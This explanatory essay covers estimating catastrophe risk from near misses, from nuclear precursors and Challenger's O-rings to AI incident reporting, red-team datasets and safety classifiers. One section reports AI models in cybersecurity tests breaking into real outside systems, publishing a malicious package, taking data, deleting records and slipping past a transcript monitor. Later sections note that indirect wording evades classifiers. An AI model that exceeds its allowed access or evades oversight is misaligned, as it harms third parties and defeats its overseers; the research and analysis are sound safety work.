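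Strictly, the near-miss rate in this equation has to include the close calls that ended in disaster. Omitting them makes no practical difference when the conversion probability is 1 in 2,000, but it would halve the estimate if half of all slides killed someone.

The near-miss rate is usually easy to estimate. Ten years would produce about 400 slides, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 10%. But 400 slides without a crash are compatible with any conversion probability from zero to about 1 in 130, so estimating that probability requires another source of information. The equation also covers only disasters that develop from the near miss. It leaves out, for example, a driver who faints on a dry road and kills a pedestrian without sliding.

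### Calculating the conversion probability from a plant model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed near misses this way since 1979, with damage to the reactor core as the disaster of concern. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff review every event report that plant operators must file and pick out the events that might have led to core damage. Where no suitable risk evaluation exists, they use a computer model of that plant to calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong.

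A simplified example with invented numbers shows the principle. A plant loses its outside power supply. Core damage follows only if both emergency generators fail (2% each), a steam-driven pump also fails (5%) and nobody restores power in time (20%):

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.000004

That is 4 in a million, which happens to be the NRC's figure for a real loss of power at the South Texas plant in July 2024. If one generator had already been out of order, the result would be 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 200 in a million.

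Broken equipment counts as a near miss even if nothing else goes wrong before it is repaired. In 2024 the NRC assessed a generator fault at the North Anna plant that lasted 93 days. If the plant in the example had such a fault, and lost outside power once every 30 years on average, it would have a 0.85% chance of losing power during those 93 days. The fault would then add 0.0085 × (200 − 4), or about 1.7 in a million, to the chance of core damage. The NRC calls a fault a *precursor* if it adds at least 1 in a million.

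The multiplication assumes that the two generators fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both rises from 0.04% to about 0.23%, and core damage becomes almost six times as likely. A model that omits the shared cause will make the near miss look much safer than it was. The same goes for any route to core damage that the engineers haven't thought of.

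*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. The count alone is a poor measure of risk, because two of the 74, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

The count also depends on the threshold, which is higher at some plants than at others for events such as power losses and reactor shutdowns. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 had a conversion probability of 6 in a million and did not count as a precursor, but the South Texas power loss did, with a probability of 4 in a million.

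### Extrapolating the gap between vehicles

Traffic engineers have no equivalent of a plant model, so they often measure how close each conflict came to a crash. One common measure is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. A gap of zero means both were there at once, so they crashed. If gaps become rarer in a regular way as they get shorter, engineers can fit a curve to them and extend it to zero to estimate how often crashes happen, just as extreme value theory is used to forecast the worst query.

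Suppose cameras film a junction for 1,000 hours.

| Gap shorter than | Number in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | 200 |
| 1.5 seconds | 20 |
| 1.0 second | 2 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.2 (extrapolated) |
| 0 seconds (crash) | 0.02 (extrapolated) |

The number of events falls tenfold for each half second the gap shortens, so the estimate is 0.02 crashes per 1,000 hours, or about one every six years. If any gap under one second counts as a near miss, there are 2 near misses per 1,000 hours, and the conversion probability is 0.02/2 = 1%.

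The estimate assumes that the pattern continues below one second, where nobody has observed it. If the number of gaps fell by a factor of five instead of ten with each half second below that point, crashes would be four times as common as the estimate. The method also assumes that a crash is an extreme case of whatever produces short gaps. But alert drivers who judge the gaps well produce many of the short ones, while many crashes involve a driver who never saw the other vehicle. Filming alert drivers for longer would not help to estimate how often other drivers look away.

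### The Challenger O-rings

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers had a record of near misses with the part that failed. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the PRESIDENTIAL COMMISSION on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* explains that each joint had two O-rings so that the second could hold if the first did not seal. On seven earlier flights, hot gas had damaged O-rings in these joints, but the shuttle returned each time.

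The forecast for launch time was 31°F (about −1°C). The evening before, engineers and managers from NASA and from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference about whether the cold would affect the O-rings. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the discussion by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989). The participants had a plot of the seven flights with damage. Since it showed damage at both ends of the temperature range, they concluded there was no evidence of a temperature effect. The plot left out the flights without damage because the people who made it felt that those flights contributed no information.

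| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

The last column alone shows damage on four cold flights and three warm ones, with no apparent pattern. With the undamaged flights included, the damage rate is 100% in the cold and 16% in the warm. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250. Leaving out the undamaged flights, as the shuttle engineers did, can hide a pattern, and so can lacking data on the planes that crashed, as Wald did.

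Cherry also notes that the participants' conclusion depended heavily on a single flight. The warmest launch with damage had two damaged O-rings. If only one had been damaged, the incomplete plot would have looked less like a U and more like a downward slope, and the participants might have reached the right answer despite the missing data.

Even the full record included no flight as cold as the forecast for the launch. The coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F, 22 degrees above the forecast, and it had suffered the most damage. Some participants therefore wanted to wait until the temperature rose above 53°F. Morton Thiokol recommended launching, and in its fax to NASA it described the temperature data as "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blowby" (hot gas getting past the first ring). It also noted in the fax that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat.

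Dalal and colleagues fitted a curve to all 23 flights. For each of the six main O-rings in these joints, it relates the probability p of damage to the temperature t in °F:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

This gives each ring a 14% chance of damage at 60°F and an 82% chance at 31°F, so the expected damage on the morning of the launch was about five of the six rings. Because there were so few cold flights, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one ring to all six.

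A damaged ring was only a near miss, because a disaster required the whole joint to fail. Dalal and colleagues estimated the probability of such a failure at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. Both figures are consistent with about one damaged joint in 36 failing completely, since six joints that each have an 82% chance of damage would then give roughly 13%, and six with a 14% chance would give roughly 2%. On this reading, nearly all the extra danger came from the higher rate of near misses. Cold may also have made a damaged joint more likely to fail completely, since stiff rubber would make the backup ring slower to seal too.

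Dalal and colleagues also derived a distribution to express how unsure they were of the 13%. At 31°F it has a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%. The distribution doesn't show whether the curve has the right shape below 53°F, where there were no flights, but the case for waiting didn't depend on that shape. If cooling below 53°F had made no further difference, the same calculation would give about 4%, which is still twice the risk at 60°F.

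### Whether minor events predict disasters

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury, there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. His ratio became a foundation of workplace safety, and many safety managers took it to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent big ones in proportion. Critics reply that nobody can check the figures, because Heinrich's original records have not survived, and that the ratio mixes accidents with different causes.

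Mixing different kinds of accidents in one count is the more serious problem. Suppose a factory has 290 slips on wet floors and ten loads that fall from a crane each year. One in 100,000 slips kills someone, compared with one in 50 falling loads. Floor mats that prevented every slip would eliminate 97% of the accidents but only reduce expected deaths from 0.203 to 0.200 a year.

In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared the rate of non-fatal incidents and accidents at each major American airline from 1990 to early 1996 with the chance that a passenger on a random flight would die. Airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have slightly lower death risks. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. They also note that from the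 early 1970s to the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled while the death risk fell by two-thirds.

This is good evidence against ranking airlines by their incidents, but weaker evidence that incidents and crashes have different causes. The seven largest long-established airlines and their predecessors had only 15 accidents with passenger deaths in ten years, and Barnett and Wang calculated that chance alone could explain the differences between them. If the airlines were equally safe, nothing could have predicted which would have more deaths. With ten airlines, a correlation of −0.34 could easily arise by chance.

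A safer airline may also record more non-fatal events because it is more diligent about reporting them. And if its crews are better at getting everyone out of a burning plane, some accidents that would have been fatal will be recorded as non-fatal. That would produce a negative correlation even if every airline had the same number of fires, and the effect should be strongest for serious accidents, as it was in Barnett and Wang's data.

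Near misses are most informative when they are an earlier stage of the disaster itself and chance determines how far events progress. O-ring damage met this condition, because hot gas had to get past the rings to destroy the shuttle. Slips and falling loads happen through different sequences of events, so data on one is of little use for predicting the other. A practical test is whether the measure that would prevent the near miss would also have prevented the disaster.

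### Why people learn the wrong lesson

People who survive a near miss may feel safer afterward. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager who had escaped failure by luck about as highly as the successful one, and significantly higher than the one who failed.

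Further experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. In one experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, everyone received the same data about failures, but only some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Overall, people with near-miss information saw less risk and were more likely to choose the dangerous option.

Feeling somewhat safer after a near miss can be reasonable. If a homeowner thinks a hurricane has either a 10% or a 50% chance of flooding the house, and considers both equally likely, the expected chance is 30%. After one hurricane without a flood, it falls to 24%. But someone who already knows the chance is 30% has no reason to revise it after a near miss.

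How people react to a near miss also depends on how it looks to them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. A homeowner can easily take a storm that does no damage as proof that the house is sound, but less easily if a tree lands a metre from the bedroom. People could interpret the shuttle's O-rings either way, because the rings had burned but the joints had held.

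If a crew becomes bolder after each lucky escape, last year's near-miss rate is too low to use in the near-miss equation this year.

### What voluntary reports leave out

American nuclear operators have a legal duty to report, but most systems for collecting near misses are voluntary. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) attributes the system's success partly to NASA running it instead of the aviation regulator. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. A similar scheme for American railways attracted only 23 of 800 companies.

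Voluntary reports leave out near misses that nobody noticed, that seemed too trivial to write up, or that someone would rather hide. Wei and Heim cite research showing that fear of reprisal is one of the main reasons people don't report incidents, even in anonymous systems. A lack of confidentiality can also change which kinds of incidents people report.

The number of reports is therefore the product of two unknowns:

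reports = near misses × chance that someone reports a near miss

Suppose an airline has 1,000 near misses in one year and its staff report 10% of them. The next year it has 500, but a campaign persuades staff to report 40%. Reports rise from 100 to 200 while near misses fall by half. This is Wald's selection formula with "reporting" in place of "survival". Even with a complete count of near misses, calculating their rate requires the total number of flights, including the uneventful ones that nobody reports.

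Overlapping sources can sometimes reveal how many events went unrecorded. If one system recorded 80 events, another recorded 50, and 40 appear in both, then the second system caught half of the events in the first. It presumably caught about half of all events too, so the total is about 100. The calculation fails if both systems miss some events for the same reason.

Coverage can be very good when an event leaves physical traces and many people can report it. Wei and Heim mention an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the regulator's systems, which draw on at least ten sources besides the main one. Coverage may be worse for events that leave no physical trace, such as a pilot almost lining up with the wrong runway.

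When the reporting rate is unknown, voluntary reports are much better for discovering kinds of hazard than for measuring how often they occur. One honest account of a confusing cockpit switch may be enough to get it redesigned, no matter how many similar mistakes went unreported.

### Reporting rules for AI

AI has nothing comparable yet. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, November 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that reporting is especially important for AI because many risks become apparent only after release.

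Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, to look for lessons for AI. They distinguish four stages on the way to harm. If a chatbot tends to confuse two drug doses, that is a flaw in the system. The flaw becomes a dangerous situation when a hospital starts using the chatbot. If a nurse spots a wrong dose before giving it, that is a near miss, and if the patient receives it and falls ill, it is a harm event. Wei and Heim count only near misses and harm events as incidents.

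Anyone who sets up a reporting system has to decide seven things: its purpose, who reports to whom, which types of incident count, how close to harm an event has to come, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity and what happens after a report. The purpose constrains most of the other choices. Holding companies accountable requires compulsory reports and a regulator that can act on them, while learning from incidents depends on people volunteering their mistakes, which they are unlikely to do if a report may lead to a fine. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both purposes, so separate systems may be necessary.

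Aviation's approach to near misses may not work for AI. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some aviation schemes depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. And a near miss with a general-purpose model could happen in a hospital, a bank or someone's home, and no single regulator covers all of these places.

The laws adopted so far deal mainly with harm that has already happened.

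| Law | Events that developers have to report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), harm from a "catastrophic risk", certain kinds of deception by a model | Covered only by the deception clause |
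| New York's RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | Covered only by the deception clause |

The deception clause applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. Under this definition, a developer does not have to report a model that escapes its control and hurts nobody, unless the model also deceives the developer.

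In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) object that waiting for harm makes little sense when the developer can't see it. A company may discover that its model helped someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next. They propose a short list of events that would always require escalation, much as countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

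Gomez and colleagues tested their own rules on ten incidents. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The exposure had done little damage but could have done a great deal, and the near-miss rule correctly raised an alert. But the rules discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves had labelled a near miss. So adding near misses to a law would not guarantee that the important ones are flagged.

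### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional company's computer. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

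| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside party's system, then stopped on recognising that it was real |
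| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

These incidents did some harm, but they were also near misses for something much worse. Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them, and PyPI removed the package within an hour. None of the four incidents seems to meet SB 53's definition, because Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries and found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did.

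Investigators can rerun an AI near miss, which was impossible with a shuttle flight. Anthropic restarted the internal research model from points in its record, and in most of the reruns the model carried on with the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Such reruns come close to measuring a conversion probability directly, although in the longer ones another model had to invent the responses of the outside systems.

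Anthropic's earlier tests had turned up milder versions of the same behaviour, such as models reasoning their way around a rule or taking reckless shortcuts, but nothing in the results indicated that it could be this severe. Anthropic says it had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The tests also failed to show how much one training choice mattered. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises in respecting boundaries. That version scored slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

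Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three incidents, which Anthropic then considered closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. The September assessment gives reasons to doubt that this belief explains what Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps.

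Anthropic then edited the record and reran the model from it to see what would have stopped it. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding stronger evidence that the target was real raised how often it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It went outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when the model had just read it, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since.

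Such an incident might also go unrecorded. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reviews transcripts for reckless behaviour, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor had also accepted the repeated claims that everything was simulated. A developer who relied on it to collect near misses would probably have missed the worst of the four.

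Anthropic has since built tests that recreate the conditions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs of an exercise with no permitted solution. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These figures are hard to interpret, partly because another AI system was trying to bring out bad behaviour and because models that concluded they were in a simulation were right this time.

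They also give only the probability that a near miss becomes a disaster, not how often near misses happen. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs, or one run in 69 million. But in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts where the model might have reached the internet found six such runs, or one in 23,500. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, and Anthropic says it does not know how often impossible tasks and unclear limits arise in it.

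## Red-team datasets and the failures they do not contain

Anthropic's tests gave no warning of the 2026 break-ins partly because nobody had written an exercise without a permitted solution. *Red-team datasets*, which record deliberate attempts to make an AI system misbehave and label which ones succeeded, have the same limit. Unlike the safe records in earlier sections, they contain plenty of failures, but only those that somebody thought to provoke and somebody recognised.

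### Collecting attacks and training on them

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built an early large dataset. Over eight months, 324 American crowdworkers held 38,961 conversations with the company's models and tried to make them say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible answers, and at the end rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Nobody told the workers what counted as harmful. They reported success in about 35% of conversations.

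Ganguli and colleagues then used the workers' choices to train a preference model to predict which of two answers a worker would find less harmful. This gave them a harmlessness score for any answer, which they used to build two systems. One wrote 16 answers each time and showed only the two with the best scores. They trained the other to write answers that scored well. They published the transcripts and ratings after filtering out personal details, but did not release the preference model.

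Most *safety classifiers* today are language models that read a request, and sometimes the answer, and score how likely it is to be unsafe. Training raises the score for examples labelled unsafe and lowers it for those labelled safe. The developer then chooses a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of ordinary harmless requests exceed.

Newer datasets often come from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which people attacked AI agents through the material the agents read while working. The organisers removed duplicates, then sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and unwanted behaviour, which left 2,679 attacks covering 41 behaviours. They published the testing software and some attacks on models with public weights, but withheld the rest. They gave AI companies the attacks on their own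 models, and gave everything to government institutes in Britain and the United States. A competition dataset from the year before, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), is also private and contains 4,700 attacks selected by a strict automated judge.

Labelling has become more professional too. For the dataset in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), a stable team of 20 to 30 annotators learned a fixed list of harm categories and had to pass an exam before they started.

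### How failures stay out of the data

Wald's selection formula applies here with three factors in place of survival:

P(kind of failure in the dataset) ∝ P(someone tries it) × P(it works on the model) × P(a labeller recognises it)

Suppose attackers try one kind of request 1,000 times, it works in 20% of attempts, and labellers recognise 90% of the successes. The dataset then has 180 examples of that kind of attack succeeding. Attackers try a second kind only 10 times. It works in 50% of attempts, but labellers recognise only 20% of the successes, so the dataset has one example. Judged by the number of examples, the first kind looks 180 times as important, although the second is 2.5 times as likely to work.

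Ganguli and colleagues found gaps in the attacks people tried. They observed no attacks that involved writing harmful code, even though their models had been trained partly on code. Their own informal tests also turned up successful kinds of attack that are missing from the dataset. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks. Workers were paid per set of five conversations, which gave them little reason to keep exploring once they found something that worked, so some filled in the same template repeatedly.

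*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners and reports that their disciplinary backgrounds influence whether they treat red-teaming as exploration or as classification.

The second factor depends on the model under attack. Almost half of the 2022 conversations were with a single large model whose only protection was a set of example conversations showing good behaviour. Anthropic used those attacks to train some of the other models in the study, which made the same attacks less likely to work on them. Old datasets therefore contain failures that new ones mostly lack, because developers have since trained models to avoid them. A classifier trained only on a new dataset may miss those older failures.

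Labellers can recognise only harms they understand. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers had the expertise to judge instructions for making drugs or explosives. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among them and the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotator in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem. Someone who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

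Wan and colleagues also applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two models. All eight judged 918 answers to be failed attacks and 10 to be successful. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator counted as successful attacks. One evaluator rated the first model as more vulnerable and another rated the second as more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference. The human labels came from one person, but the disagreement between evaluators doesn't depend on them.

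Part of the problem is that evaluators judge different things. Some check whether the model did what the request asked, and others check whether the answer could cause harm. Even a label of the second kind describes only the text, not what happened after someone read it. Instructions that would never work can be counted as a successful attack. A correct answer to a harmless-looking question may also supply the last step of a real plot. Only incident reports from actual use can show what people did with an answer.

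### The chance of a new kind of failure

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen. It concerns unknown kinds of failure, whereas the forecasts of rare outputs described earlier concern behaviours that somebody has already defined. The usual way to calculate it is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes and I. J. Good published in 1953:

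missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose a red team's 400 successful attempts fall into 60 kinds, 24 of which appear only once. The estimate is then that about 6% (24/400) of further successes will be of a new kind.

This works because a success picked at random from the 400 differs in kind from the other 399 exactly when its kind appears once in the whole set, and the chance of that is 24/400. The next success after the 400 has about the same chance of being a new kind, since it is compared with 400 others instead of 399.

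*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the estimate. With N independent observations from one distribution, the error is, with 95% confidence, at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

With 400 successes, the guaranteed limit on the error is 26 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 260,000 successes. The guarantee is very conservative because it has to cover every possible distribution. In the example, the error would more typically be one or two points.

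The assumption that all attacks come from one distribution is harder to satisfy. The 6% estimate applies only if the attackers, their methods and the model stay the same. If programmers had joined the crowdworkers in 2022, they would probably have tried code-related attacks at once, even if very few kinds of attack had appeared only once before. Repeated attacks also distort the estimate. If 100 of the 400 successes came from one worker's template and were all of one kind, leaving them out would raise the estimate to 24/300, or 8%.

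The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. It is zero if the analyst sorts the successes into ten broad categories that each contain several, and 100% if every differently worded prompt is its own kind. Nor does the estimate measure severity. It is 6% whether the 24 rare kinds are all mild insults or all instructions for weapons.

Software testing suits the method better. A *fuzzer* tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it breaks. *STADS* (2018) treats the behaviours a fuzzer triggers as species an ecologist might discover. If a million inputs have triggered 50 behaviours exactly once each, the chance that the next input triggers a new one is about 1 in 20,000. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared, this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would be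 a new behaviour. The rule of three gives a tighter limit on that chance, 3 in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when further testing of the same kind has stopped finding anything new.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to machine learning by also counting situations that appear too rarely in the data for a system to handle reliably. It notes that earlier work on unseen events gave less attention to their connection to risk after release.

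Published red-team datasets are often unsuitable for the calculation. In the 2026 competition dataset, a kind of attack that appears once may have been common before the organisers removed duplicates and applied the limit of nine. Interest in the question seems limited, since only 11 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed measured how diverse the attacks were.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

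Testing a classifier on prompts from outside a dataset is a more direct way to find out what the dataset lacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten classifiers 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Every classifier with reported results was less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

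These figures need correcting because about 500 of the published prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A classifier that lets nearly everything through would do better on the published prompts than on the new ones for that reason alone. The table uses Young's totals to calculate how many harmful prompts each classifier caught. It gives ranges because we don't know how each classifier labeled the 10 harmless new prompts.

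| Classifier | Accuracy: published, new | Harmful published prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91%, 34% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87%, 42% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 85%, 47% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51%, 25% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 56%, 50% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34% |

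The three best classifiers lost a large part of their ability to detect harm, but Llama Guard 3 8B's apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. Young recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 for its small drop, but that classifier caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either group and misjudged a third of the harmless ones.

The cause of the drops is uncertain. The classifiers' training data may have included the published prompts, or the new prompts may be harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to evade detection. Some labels are also debatable. One example of a hard-to-detect prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Many labellers would probably call that harmless.

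Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, avoided the problem of comparing different prompts by changing only the wording. Karne took 647 harmful requests, had a language model write blunt, direct and indirect versions of each, and checked that the intent was the same. In eight attempts at each version, Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once.

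The classifiers were also worse at catching indirect requests. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Gemma had refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. The best classifier missed 153 of these, and the worst missed 321. Karne also tested *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of the text, and they missed between 259 and 270 of the 344.

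Combining classifiers hardly helped, because they tended to miss the same requests and each extra classifier added false alarms. If their failures had been independent, two classifiers that each missed 40% of dangerous requests would together have missed only 16%. Karne tested pairs that flagged a request whenever either classifier did. With the total false alarm rate held at 1%, no pair did better than the best single classifier.

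Classifiers can generalise well when only the topic is new. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed all prompts on certain risk topics from the training data, then tested the classifier on those topics. In three of four cases, it did about as well as when trained on the full data. But the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so their style was familiar. Together with Karne's results, this suggests that an unfamiliar way of asking may be a bigger problem than an unfamiliar harm, although no single study tested both.

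A model can be less safe on subjects that are rare in its training data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which studies the safety training of the model itself, the model gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time in harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the others. Part of that gap may exist because some of the rare categories were inherently harder. A different training method reduced the two rates to 7.5% and 4.4%.

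Young and Karne tested only English, but Young cites earlier studies in which classifiers consistently did worse in other languages. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a useful design for future tests. It divides harms into different categories for testing than for training, uses different language models to write the test examples, and checks whether the classifier can distinguish one kind of harm from a closely related one.

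### Adding synthetic examples

A language model can write the kinds of examples that attackers have not supplied. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on versions of 450 harmful requests and tested it on 197 others and on 24 outside benchmarks. In the table, "harmless, indirect" and "harmless, alarming words" are false-alarm rates, the second for questions such as how to kill a computer process.

| Training data | Caught, of indirect requests Gemma answers | Harmless, indirect | Harmless, alarming words | Caught, on outside benchmarks |
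|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

In the third row, every indirect request in the rewritten data was harmful, so the classifier learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of the resulting false alarms but also reduced detection somewhat. Karne roughly halved the false alarms on alarming words, to 4.8%, by adding more harmless examples that contained such words and penalizing changes to the scores of harmless text.

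The choice of harmless examples can also make a classifier miss harmful requests. Karne added 1,350 requests from an existing collection to the data in the second row. These requests were safe but resembled harmful ones. Detection of the indirect harmful requests fell from 42% to 4%, because most of the added requests were also indirect and all were labeled "safe".

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories, and had language models generate training examples from it. The synthetic harmless examples were crucial for resisting attacks without many false alarms, and leaving out any group of harmless categories reduced performance.

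Synthetic data can therefore correct the overrepresentation of certain wordings in a red-team dataset, but it helps less with harms that nobody has imagined. A language model can write thousands of variations on a category, though in this method someone first has to list the category or at least ask for something close to it.

### Detecting deception without confirmed examples

For most harms, developers can check a suspicious answer. This is much harder for *strategic deception*, in which an AI system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, because a successfully deceptive answer would look honest. Researchers hope to detect deception with probes on the model's internal activity, but testing a probe requires confirmed examples of both deception and honesty.

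*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that there are not yet good enough examples of AI deception to test a detector on. A false statement is not enough to show deception, because it may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but this may have nothing in common with deliberate deception. To tell the two apart, researchers need to check whether the behaviour changes with what the other party believes.

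Role-play also makes dishonesty harder to identify. In a scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent whom the US president asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and adrenaline, as if writing a novel. The benchmark would label this dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would likely write such prompts, AI safety researchers were among its most common guesses.

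A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. In most MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing was enough to make it abandon its claim. If Gemini had accepted that it was Qwen, its statements were mistaken but not deceptive.

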